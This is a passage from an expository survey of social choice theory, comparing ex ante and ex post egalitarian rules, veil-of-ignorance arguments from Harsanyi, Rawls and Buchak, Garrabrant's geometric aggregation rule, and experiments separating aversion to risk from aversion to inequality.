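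Harsanyi imagined a technology that could reassign genes among people at random. Few of us would think it morally better to use it, though someone who believes in fair lotteries might seem committed to that view. Sen pointed out that the example is also a problem for Harsanyi. If the new lottery leaves the sum of utilities unchanged, a utilitarian must be indifferent to holding it, but most people would object to it.

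### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome's reply keeps expected utility and changes the description of the outcomes. If B loses without having had a chance, something bad has happened to B besides losing, and B's utility should reflect it. Suppose this unfairness lowers B's utility by half a point. One-sided without a toss then gives 9 and 0.5, an average of 4.75, while the coin toss still gives 9 and 1 in some order, an average of 5. Harsanyi's planner can prefer the toss without violating independence, because its outcomes are no longer the same as those of One-sided and Reversed without a toss. This also removes the re-toss problem, because once A has won fairly, giving A the prize wrongs nobody and the planner has no reason to toss again.

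Fleurbaey argues similarly that if a fair lottery matters, then utilities of 4 and 0 after a lottery are better than 4 and 0 without one, so using the same numbers in both cases leaves out something relevant. He finds it natural to include the chance of winning in B's own utility, because having had that chance is a fact about B personally.

Without some restriction, the same move would rescue any pattern of choice. If someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, we could say that an apple chosen over an orange is a different outcome from an apple refused for a banana. Her preferences would then no longer be circular, and no preferences would violate the axioms. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This gives the axioms some content again, but we then have to decide whether lost chances matter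 before we can apply independence to the coin toss, so independence cannot be an argument against Diamond.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, mentions a second difficulty, which Broome raised. The unfairness of what happens on heads may depend on what would have happened on tails, so it may not be part of the outcome on heads. This is a problem for the aggregation theorem, whose proof combines outcomes freely at any odds. For example, "B loses a fair toss" cannot be the certain result of a prospect, because a toss that B is certain to lose isn't fair.

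The ex post rule is sensitive to description for a different reason. Suppose the 4.5 that Compromise gives each person is an average, because a flood next year will hit one of their two farms, at even odds, leaving its owner with 1 and the other person with 8. With the flood included, Compromise scores only 1.91 ex post, less than One-sided, but it still scores 2.12 ex ante because each person's expectation remains 4.5. Mongin and Pivato report that Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse constructed a case in which an ex post planner's preference flips back and forth each time she describes the outcomes more finely, so unlike an ex ante planner, she needs to know how much detail to include.

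### A planner who remembers the toss

Epstein and Segal think that Diamond was right about the axiom and look for something weaker to put in its place. They keep expected utility for individuals, and they require the social ranking to favour an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Two further axioms replace independence:

1. Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two options, but someone prefers one of them and someone else prefers the other, then a fair toss between them is better than either.
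2. Mixture symmetry: if two options are equally good, then mixing them at odds of 75 to 25 is as good as mixing them at 25 to 75.

They defend mixture symmetry on the grounds that a planner who is indifferent between two options has judged the competing claims balanced. If she then preferred the mixture that favours A's side, she would contradict that judgement.

With a technical continuity condition, the axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, built from their squares and products. The simplest example for two people is the product of their expected utilities, which equals the square of their average minus their variance. The coin toss scores 25, Compromise 20.25 and One-sided 25 − 16 = 9. The ex ante square-root rule ranks the three options in the same order but fails mixture symmetry. It scores One-sided and a certain 4 for each person equally,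 at 2, but a mixture of the two scores 2.053 with a 75 per cent chance of One-sided and 2.047 with a 25 per cent chance. A planner could reasonably care less about this tiny difference than about the choice between the coin toss and Compromise.

Epstein and Segal's answer to the re-toss problem applies to both rules. After heads, the planner should assess the whole process, including the 9 that B would have had on tails. If she carries out One-sided, A and B each had an expectation of 5 before the toss, which scores 2.24 under the square-root rule. If her policy is to toss again after heads, A can expect 5 after heads and 1 after tails, or 3 overall, while B can expect 7 overall. That policy scores 2.19, so she gives A the prize.

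Consistency of this kind can leave the loser of the toss worse off. In Epstein and Segal's example, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and the planner has two units of money to hand out. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two are worth 3. If social welfare is the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Once the coin has landed, a planner who forgot the toss would give both units of money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2, but a planner who remembers it still gives the loser only one.

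The theory avoids tossing for ever by taking past tosses into account, but it doesn't specify which ones count. Epstein and Segal reply to Harsanyi's gene example that nature has already tossed the coin, so a second toss after birth would make things worse. Suppose, though, that a country must send one of two people to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. If nature's lottery counts, the country could draft everyone with green eyes and call the rule fair, because nobody chose their eye colour. Epstein and Segal say that a lottery is better if society is still indifferent about which of the two to draft, and that their model leaves open whether society is indifferent in this case.

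### Procedures that people care about

Karni thinks Harsanyi's axioms are sound but that Harsanyi applied them to the wrong options. Harsanyi treated a coin toss for the good like any other risk, whereas Karni regards it as a procedure and holds that a full description of a society includes the procedure that gave people what they have. He therefore treats procedures as the basic outcomes and requires expected utility only for lotteries that select a procedure.

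Harsanyi's theorem then yields a weighted sum of individual utilities, but these are utilities for procedures. In Karni's example, A gets the good with probability α, A's utility is √α, and B's is √(1 − α). Giving the good to either person for certain produces a sum of 1, while a fair toss produces the highest possible sum, about 1.41. A would still prefer to get the good for certain. Karni attributes the concave shape of the utilities to each person's own sense of fairness.

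This account distinguishes between two lotteries with the same odds, and Karni explains the difference by adapting a story from Mark Machina. A mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. If she tosses a coin in another room and announces who is going, the children see only that she has favoured one of them. If she tosses it in front of them, they see a fair procedure. Karni's thought experiment adds a "veil of amnesia" to the veil of ignorance. People choose how to select a procedure, knowing that they will later remember the procedure but not how they selected it.

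Karni's theory also makes a testable prediction. Suppose A, B and C each need a kidney and only one is available. One procedure gives them chances of 40, 60 and 0 per cent, and another gives them 40, 30 and 30 per cent. According to Karni, Epstein and Segal's approach implies that A is indifferent, because A's own chance is the same in both and fairness enters only through the social ranking, while his own approach implies that A may well prefer the second procedure because it treats B and C more fairly.

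However, Karni's solution does not work if A and B care only about themselves. A's utility is then α and B's is 1 − α, so the sum is 1 whatever the procedure, and the toss is worth no more than giving the good to A. Diamond's objection was that B deserves a chance, and it is strange for this to depend on whether A and B care about fairness.

### Fleurbaey's ex post rule

Fleurbaey starts from the ex post side and wants to keep dominance. He argues that a planner would surely follow an adviser who shared the planner's values and knew how every chance event would turn out. If one option is better than another in every state, the planner knows what the adviser would recommend, even without knowing which state will occur.

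But he thinks that the usual ex post rule overrides people's preferences too often. In a shared toss, A and B both get 9 on heads and both get 1 on tails, so each expects 5. The square-root rule scores heads at 3 and tails at 1, which averages to 2, so the planner rejects the shared toss in favour of Compromise. Concern about inequality cannot justify this, because A and B always end up equal. The planner is just more cautious on their behalf than they are themselves.

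Fleurbaey's remedy is to calculate Atkinson's equal amount, known as the equally distributed equivalent, for each final outcome, and then average these amounts over chance events. With square roots, the equal amount is the square of the average root, which is again 4 for One-sided. When everyone has the same amount, it is that amount.

| Option | Equivalent on heads | Equivalent on tails | Fleurbaey's score | Square roots, ex post |
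|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| Coin toss | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| One-sided | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The shared toss moves from a tie for last place to first, while the other three keep their order. The version published in 2010 singles out this class of rules as the only one that avoids the serious drawbacks of the older approaches. Besides dominance, the argument uses the Pareto condition only when there is no risk or when everyone faces exactly the same risk. In the running example, the coin toss produces 9 and 1 in either order. Both outcomes are as good as 4 each, so by dominance the coin toss is as good as 4 each for certain. The shared toss gives everyone the same gamble, so the planner should value it as they do, at 5. In general, the planner can replace every outcome with its equal equivalent and then rank the options by the expected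 utility that everyone shares.

Some people would still resist the shared toss, because bad luck would be a catastrophe for everybody. Fleurbaey suspects they are thinking of later generations whose existence a catastrophe might endanger, but the population in his model already includes everyone affected, now or later.

His rule still violates ex ante Pareto when risk creates inequality. It ranks Compromise above the coin toss, 4.5 to 4, although A and B both expect more from the toss. It also makes the ranking of one person's risks depend on the utility of people the choice does not affect. Suppose A can have either a sure 4.5 or an even chance of 9 or 1, and B's utility is fixed. If B has 0, the gamble scores 1.25 and the sure amount 1.13, so the rule favours the gamble. If B has 100, the gamble scores 36.25 and the sure amount 36.73, so the rule favours the sure amount. B might be someone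 who died centuries ago, and other economists have described the problem as having to take account of the "utility of the dead". Fleurbaey acknowledges this problem.

### What no egalitarian rule can combine

The running example proves that a planner who thinks Compromise is better than both One-sided and Reversed cannot satisfy both dominance and ex ante Pareto. Compromise is better than the result of the coin toss on heads and on tails, so dominance puts it above the toss. But A and B both expect more from the toss, so ex ante Pareto puts the toss above Compromise. The proof uses neither independence nor expected utility for the social ranking, so adopting a different theory of risk doesn't avoid the conflict if that theory includes dominance. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber cite several papers from 2008 to 2014 that generalise the conflict between respecting individual choices and dominance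 in this way.

Mixing the two orders of averaging doesn't help either. Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed rules that take a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score. With square roots and any positive weight on the ex ante score, the coin toss beats One-sided, as Diamond wanted. If that weight is above about 0.51, the toss also beats Compromise and the planner violates dominance. Below that, Compromise beats the toss and she violates ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures add up the drawbacks of both approaches.

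An egalitarian might therefore look for cases in which people's agreement deserves less respect, such as A's and B's shared support for the bet on a horse race. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. Mongin and Pivato show that even this restricted condition can favour the wrong policy. Suppose there are three possible states, with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. One policy gives both people 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second. Another gives them 100 in the second state only. A learns privately that the third state is impossible, and B learns privately that the first is. Each now thinks that the first policy has a 96 per cent chance of giving them 100, so they agree on the odds and on the choice. But their combined evidence leaves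 only the second state, in which that policy gives them nothing. This does not justify an ex post planner in overriding A and B about a fair coin, since neither has evidence that the other lacks.

Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of vNM utility functions and ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. Otherwise the person reserves judgement. The usual Pareto condition does not apply if A prefers Compromise to One-sided and B cannot decide. Kurata and Nakamura also require that if nobody considers One-sided at least as good as Compromise, the planner should not either.

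They assume that all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Their requirement then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each person's set, the planner's set includes a suitable weighted sum of those functions. An earlier theorem by Eric Danan, Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed that, under the usual Pareto condition, every function the planner uses must be such a sum, but the planner could still ignore some of the combinations. If both conditions hold and everyone has the same set of functions, the planner must have that set too. Diamond's preference is still impossible, because the coin toss scores halfway between One-sided and Reversed under each of the planner's functions, so the planner can never rank it above both.

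## How cautious a chooser behind the veil should be

Harsanyi's impartial observer prefers One-sided to Compromise because she treats the chance of being B like any other risk and takes the plain average. A more cautious observer would prefer Compromise. According to the veil argument, her caution about who she will be becomes society's aversion to inequality. Rawls thought she should consider only the worst position in society. Others have proposed rules between his and Harsanyi's.

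### Rawls's grounds for maximin

The parties behind Rawls's veil choose principles for the main institutions of their society. They don't know their class, talents or aims in life, and they compare principles by the primary goods each would give them, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and then apply maximin to the remaining goods, a rule he called the difference principle.

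Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls considered maximin reasonable. The parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the other options might leave them in a position they could hardly accept. If 4.5 is enough for a decent life and 1 is destitution, these conditions favour Compromise, however much A would gain from One-sided.

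Rawls also considered what people could accept once the veil lifts. Under One-sided, B must accept less so that A, who is already better off, can have more. Rawls thought this was an extreme psychological demand. Under maximin, A must accept less, but is still better off than B. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, adds Rawls's argument from reciprocity, which is that A's advantages depend on a scheme of cooperation that needs B's willing support, and that A had no prior claim to those advantages.

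Harsanyi objected that under maximin a tiny loss to one person outweighs any gain to others. If a society of a million people can either give everyone 4.5 or give one person 4.4 and everyone else 9, maximin favours the first option. Rawls's three conditions hardly apply here, because 4.4 is not far below 4.5 and the potential gain is large, but the difference principle makes no exception for such cases. Buchak agrees that the better off can easily accept 10 units less so that the worse off have 20 more, but doubts that they could accept 2,000 less to give the worse off 10 more.

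Chung argues that the parties may not need to settle how cautious to be. In his model of an economy where people respond to incentives, a utilitarian society gives every member more wellbeing than a Rawlsian one if people's productive abilities differ enough. This can happen because the difference principle maximises the primary goods of the worst off rather than their wellbeing. Everyone behind the veil would then choose the utilitarian society, whatever their attitude to risk. But this argument does not help with a choice like One-sided against Compromise, where B would lose.

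### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, with a weight that depends on how likely the improvement is. If the outcomes run from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

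The risk function r converts the chance of getting at least a given improvement into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the chance rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a chance of one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

Under One-sided, the observer is sure of at least 1 and has an even chance of 8 more. With r(p) = p², this is worth 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3, less than the 4.5 that Compromise guarantees.

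| Risk function | Weight of an even chance | Value of One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) | 0.71 | 6.66 |
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 0.5 | 5 |
| r(p) = p² (risk-averse) | 0.25 | 3 |
| r(p) = 0 unless p = 1 (maximin) | 0 | 1 |

The observer prefers Compromise whenever r(½) is below 0.4375.

The same calculation works with more outcomes. In Buchak's example, someone can keep a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up, which has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's. With r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so this person keeps the job.

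A concave transform such as the square root discounts A's gain because A already has a lot. Buchak's r discounts it because it occurs in only some of the outcomes, and doesn't change the utilities. Adding 10 to every entry therefore leaves her ranking unchanged but reverses the square-root ranking. The utilities in her theory can't be vNM utilities, since someone with a curved r violates expected utility theory. A different theorem derives both the utilities and r from the person's preferences.

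Buchak holds that many risk functions are rational, because probabilities and utilities alone do not determine how much a person should care about the worse outcomes. But she thinks only some of these functions are reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, yet gives too much weight to the worst case.

### Choosing for a stranger

If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, the veil does not yet give a single welfare function, since one observer might choose One-sided and another Compromise. Buchak gets a single function by asking how we should choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know.

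Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either, but Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless we know that he would take the risk. She contrasts this with buying him ice cream when we don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavor is the default, and learning that most people like chocolate might sway us. But learning that most people would risk the heat should not sway us to apply it if a sizeable minority would refuse.

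Buchak uses such cases to derive the Risk Principle: when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. She applies it to everyone behind the veil. If they also have equal chances of being each person and agree on the utilities, they will all give the same extra weight to worse positions. The result is a welfare function that weights people by how well off they are relative to others. With r(p) = p² and two people, the worse-off person gets three quarters of the weight, so a one-point loss to that person cancels a three-point gain to the other. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism.

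Buchak's argument doesn't determine how steep the weights should be. She never gives a value for the most cautious reasonable r, so we can't tell whether r(½) is below 0.4375, which would lead the observer to choose Compromise. She notes that an observer with the risk attitude typical of real people would, oddly, favour the very rich as well as the very poor, because people tend to overweight small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes.

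Buchak supports the Risk Principle by considering the complaints people could make. The chance of a spasm is a poor excuse if heat leaves the acquaintance in intense pain, but the danger of intense pain is a good excuse if ice leaves a spasm untreated. She thinks B is likewise owed a stronger justification for ending up with 1 than A is for getting 4.5 instead of 9. But ice protects the acquaintance by giving up some relief that he himself might have had, whereas compromise protects B by giving A less. The shoulder case doesn't show how much A should give up.

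### Policies with uncertain results

Buchak considers only distributions whose results are certain. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) asks what Buchak's observer would do if the results also depended on chance. Buchak's theory at first seems to remove a difficulty for egalitarians. An ex post planner who preferred Compromise to Diamond's coin toss had to override A's and B's preference for the toss, from which each expected 5. But if A and B use r(p) = p², each values the toss at 3 and agrees with the planner.

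The agreement does not hold in other cases. Nebel's example has two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. Everyone, including the observer, uses r(p) = p².

| Prospect | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | Rank-weighted score in each state | Value to Cat, to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
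| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

The observer does not know which state will occur or which person she will be, so she has four equally likely positions to consider. Under F, two of them give 24 and two give 52, so F is worth 24 + 0.25 × 28 = 31. C and E each give 24, 32, 32 and 56, and each is worth 30, so she chooses F.

Yet by Buchak's own weights, C yields a better distribution than F in both states, 32 to 31, so the observer's choice between them violates dominance. Cat and Dan both prefer E to F, also by 32 to 31, so the observer's choice between those two violates ex ante Pareto.

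We could instead score the distribution in each state and then apply r to the scores, but this ex post method also overrides unanimous preferences. Suppose prospect D gives Cat 32 or 60 and Dan 28 or 32, while C gives Cat 32 or 56 and Dan 24 or 32. Both are better off with D, however cautious they are. But D's distributions score 29 and 39, and the planner, who discounts the chance of the better one, values D at 31.5, less than C's 32.

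The ex ante method applies r to each person's prospects first, and it ranks E above D even though D gives the better distribution in both states. A planner using this method would rather not learn which state is actual, even if she could easily find out, because once she knew, she would choose D.

Other egalitarians also have to give up either dominance or ex ante Pareto. But those who think inequality is bad in itself have a reason to override Cat and Dan, whereas Buchak says she cares only about individuals' interests. Someone could still adopt her rank weights on other grounds and use them ex post. The case for deriving them from the veil is much weaker, because the veil leads to the version that violates both dominance and ex ante Pareto.

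### Unknown chances and unknown classes

Harsanyi and Buchak give the observer exact chances of being each person, and Rawls gives her none. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers the case in between, where she has some idea of the chances but isn't sure of them. He compares a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. Many people think heads is equally likely on both coins but would pay more to bet on the fair one. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

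Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. The expected chance of winning is one half with either coin, but the actual chance is one half with the fair coin and either 0 or 1 with the other. Betting on the other coin is therefore a mean-preserving spread in the chance of winning. Many reasonable people dislike such bets, so the Risk Principle seems to require ambiguity aversion behind the veil too.

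Stefánsson represents this attitude with a theory in which the value of a position can depend on the chances of ending up in the other positions. In his example, two groups of equal size have members with utilities of 9 and 4 if we ignore everyone else. Within this unequal society, the two positions might be worth only 3 and 2, for a total score of ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Being well off is worth more when everyone else is well off too, so Stefánsson regards the result as a form of egalitarianism.

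Ambiguity aversion does not always favour equality. Suppose we know that half the members of one society have 9 and half have 1. In another society, everyone has the same amount, but we don't know whether it is 9 or 1 and think both equally likely. The observer's expected chance of having 9 is one half in each society, but she knows the chance only in the unequal one, so ambiguity aversion favours it. Stefánsson also allows for a more sceptical reading, that a veil argument so sensitive to modelling choices cannot settle disputes about distribution.

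Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, raises a different doubt, about where the probabilities come from. Equal chances of being each person do not give equal chances of being in each class, so to compare principles of justice by Buchak's method, the parties would have to know how many people each principle would place in each class. Under maximin they need to know only how the worst-off class would fare. Weithman thinks working out these numbers is probably impossible. For example, the wages that would fill the necessary jobs under a utilitarian system depend on how people value leisure, what they know of their neighbours' incomes and how prone they are to envy.

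Buchak replies that the parties should be allowed any such information that exists, because knowing class sizes would not lead them to favour themselves. Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough. If the parties choose a principle because of the class sizes it would produce in their own society, they take for granted the culture and labour markets behind those sizes, and so can't use the principle to ask whether those markets are just. He limits this objection to principles for the basic institutions of society, and accepts that Buchak's method may suit questions such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

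The objection would apply equally to Harsanyi's average if the parties used it to choose between principles. It is weaker if the observer only compares distributions already described to her, as she does with Compromise and One-sided. She then knows that the society consists of A and B, so she knows how many people have each position.

### Risks within one life and losses between lives

Rawls's best-known criticism of utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons by extending the principle of rational choice for one person to society as a whole. If A alone faces even odds of 9 or 1 and loses, A ends up with 1 but might have had 9. Under One-sided, B has 1 and a different person, A, has the 9.

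Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use this difference against the priority view, which Derek Parfit formulated. On that view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so its value is a concave function of the recipient's wellbeing. If that function is the square root, a stranger choosing for A alone should take the sure 4.5 over even odds of 9 or 1, even though the gamble gives A more expected wellbeing. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the view leaves out a significant difference: A and B have competing claims, and B's is stronger because B would be worse off, whereas nobody else has a claim when only A's prospects are at stake. They call the change in attitude between the two cases "the shift".

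Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the priority view is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He thinks it may instead disregard the unity of the individual, meaning that A's good and bad prospects belong to one life. This seems to describe the problem better. With square roots, A's gain already counts for less than B's equal loss, and the awkward result appears only when A is alone.

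Buchak says her theory explains the shift. On her theory, people may take any reasonable risk with their own lives, but only one set of weights is correct for distribution, the one that matches the most cautious reasonable attitude. Most people are less cautious than that, so they accept more risk for themselves than inequality in society. This explanation works for choices people make for themselves. But if a stranger has to choose for A alone and doesn't know A's attitude, the Risk Principle prescribes the same caution as it does between A and B, so there is no shift.

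Chung's broader criticism is that Buchak still lets a large enough gain to the better off make up for a loss to the worse off, which the separateness objection forbids. He concludes that she is accepting the objection rather than escaping it. Taken this strictly, however, the objection also rules out the priority view and leads back to maximin, where one person's loss of a tenth of a point can block any gain to a million others.

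A rule based on competing claims avoids some of these problems but is harder to express as a welfare function. Buchak explains that the strength of a person's claim depends on how they would fare relative to others affected by that choice. One-sided would then have no fixed score, because its value would depend on the other options available.

### The expected logarithm of expected utility

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a different rule for the chooser behind the veil. She first averages each person's utility over chance events, then takes the logarithm, and finally averages over who she might be:

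score = w_A log E[u_A] + w_B log E[u_B]

E[u_A] is A's expected utility, and the weights are the chooser's chances of being each person. This is an ex ante rule, and the logarithm applies only to the gamble over identity. The rule has the general form that Grant and colleagues derived for an observer who treats that gamble differently from other gambles.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers themselves, so the rule ranks options by the product of everyone's expected utilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight. With equal weights, the ranking is the same as under the plain product, which was Epstein and Segal's simplest example. The product is also the score in Nash's theory of bargaining, where each party's utility is zero if they fail to agree.

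| Option | Expected utilities | Average logarithm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5 and 5 | 1.61 | 25 |
| Compromise | 4.5 and 4.5 | 1.50 | 20.25 |
| One-sided | 9 and 1 | 1.10 | 9 |

The rule is very cautious near zero. If B had only 0.01 under One-sided, A would need 2,025 to match Compromise. But a large enough gain to A would always suffice, unless B had nothing.

*On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* derives both this kind of rule and maximin from giving members of society a veto behind the veil. Letting each member veto the acceptance of an income distribution leads to maximin, while letting each veto its rejection leads to the geometric mean, which ranks distributions by the product of their incomes when those incomes are equally weighted.

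### Weights, zero points and units

The rules also differ in what we must know about the parties. We may need to know each party's weight, and the zero point and unit size of its utility scale. We can find out which of these matter by changing one at a time in the running example and seeing whether the preferred option changes.

| Change | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One-sided | Compromise | Compromise |
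| Multiply B's utilities by 10 | Compromise | One-sided | Compromise |
| Add 8 to B's utilities | One-sided | One-sided | One-sided |
| Lower A's weight to 0.4 | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| Raise A's weight to 0.8 | One-sided | Compromise | One-sided |

The sum needs weights and units, maximin needs zero points and units, and the product needs weights and zero points. The product doesn't need units because multiplying B's utilities by 10 multiplies both products by 10, from 20.25 to 202.5 for Compromise and from 9 to 90 for One-sided, which leaves their order unchanged. Buchak's rule needs all three because it first ranks people by level and then takes a weighted sum.

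Garrabrant's proposal is attractive mainly because the product doesn't depend on units, and he is more hopeful about finding weights and zero points than a common unit. A suitable zero might be a default outcome that everyone could improve on together. The proposal fails without such a zero, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined and the product of two losses is positive.

Garrabrant also shows that rescaling utilities can make the option with the highest product the best by the other two rules as well. Suppose B's utilities are ten times larger than in the first table and the chooser may toss coins. The sum is highest for Reversed, with 1 for A and 90 for B, while maximin selects One-sided, with 9 and 10. The product is highest for a fair coin toss between Reversed and One-sided, which gives A and B expected utilities of 5 and 50. If we divide A's utilities by 5 and B's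 by 50, the toss gives each of them 1, and no option has a higher sum or a higher minimum. He proves that such a rescaling exists whenever the chooser can randomise and can give everyone positive utility at once. But the new units depend on which options are available, so they are not evidence of how much anything matters to A compared with B.

### Objections to giving up independence

Like other ex ante rules, the product violates independence. Garrabrant defends the violation with the example of a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like best. Suppose California is worth 9 to Bob and 1 to Alice, and the other utilities are as follows.

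| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 7.4 | 1.4 | 10.36 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Without the job, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of the job, they make Atlanta their second choice, because the plan already does so much for Bob. This reversal violates independence, since both plans add the same chance of California.

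The standard objection is that someone could exploit them. If the job falls through and they calculate afresh, they will pay a small fee to switch from Atlanta to Boston, although they could have planned on Boston for free. They then end up with a plan they had ranked lower, like the planner who switched to Compromise after the coin toss. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the plan, because Bob did well in the possibilities that didn't come about. Epstein and Segal's planner uses the same remedy by remembering the toss, and the drawback is similar, since Bob lives in Atlanta with 1 and has never had California. Garrabrant even thinks that a couple who never discussed the second choice should follow the plan they would have made, so their decision may depend on chances they never considered.

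Some critics give the answer that Broome gave to Diamond. Atlanta after losing the California job may be a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a California job. If so, the couple have not violated independence.

Others argue that the couple could instead go to Boston if the job falls through, with Bob promising to compensate Alice for the move, and that both might prefer this to Atlanta. Garrabrant replies that he chose a decision too large for such compensation to be practical. He agrees that if Alice and Bob could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise their combined utility at that rate and divide it between them.

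## Experiments that separate dislike of risk from dislike of inequality

Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak argued about how cautious a chooser behind the veil ought to be. Economists and psychologists have studied how cautious people actually are by asking them to choose a distribution before they learn which share they will get. These choices are hard to interpret. Suppose the entries in the first table are amounts of money, and someone behind the veil picks Compromise over One-sided. She may dislike the chance of ending up with 1 herself, or she may dislike any result where one person has 9 and another has 1.

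Suppose she scores each option by its average minus a penalty for spread:

score = average − (ρ + ι) × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the amounts, ρ is her aversion to risk and ι is her aversion to inequality. One-sided has an average of 5 and a spread of 4, and Compromise has an average of 4.5 and no spread, so she picks Compromise whenever ρ + ι is above 0.125. Someone with ρ = 0.2 who doesn't care about inequality makes the same choices behind the veil as someone with ι = 0.2 who doesn't care about risk, so we can learn only ρ + ι from such choices, however many she makes.

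To separate the two, the experimenter can offer her the same gamble, 9 or 1 at even odds, with no one else receiving the other amount. Her choice then depends only on ρ, and subtracting ρ from the sum gives ι.

### Imagined incomes and small sums of money

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, measured participants' aversion to risk through choices between imagined lotteries, and their aversion to inequality through choices between imagined societies in which they faced no risk. Median relative risk aversion, which is Atkinson's θ applied to a person's own income, was between 2 and 3. An even chance of $20,000 or $40,000 is worth about $26,700 for certain to someone with θ = 2, and about $25,300 to someone with θ = 3. They concluded that many people also care about equality for its own sake. On average, women and left-wing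 voters were more averse to both risk and inequality than other participants.

In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch 2008; journal version 2010, under the name Schildberg-Hörisch), 167 students at the University of Mannheim divided 12 units of real money between two positions. Each unit they took from the first position added only half a unit to the second, so greater equality meant a smaller total. The students earned about €16 on average.

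| Units transferred | First position | Second position | Average | Best own gamble for someone who values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 | the amount itself |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | its square root |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | its logarithm |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | only the lowest amount |

In the veil treatment, the participant had an even chance of each position, and another student received the other amount. In the risk treatment, nobody received the other amount. A smaller group played a dictator game, in which one participant decides how much another gets. The participants who decided knew they would have the first position, and they transferred only 1.61 units on average.

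| Average transfer | Own gamble | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 3.69 | 5.00 |
| All | 3.07 | 3.48 |

Women transferred 1.3 units more behind the veil than in their own gamble, while men transferred about the same amount in both. Among the 131 students who made both choices, 60 per cent of the women and 24 per cent of the men transferred more when another person was involved. About a fifth of all students transferred less, so they accepted a wider gap when someone else would get the other amount.

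Hörisch challenges the old objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would agree with Rawls, pointing out that a moderately cautious person who dislikes inequality enough may also choose an equal division of 4 units each. Behind the veil, 14 per cent of students chose the equal division, compared with 4 per cent when they gambled only for themselves. Some people, though not many, seem to reach Rawls's answer out of concern for equality.

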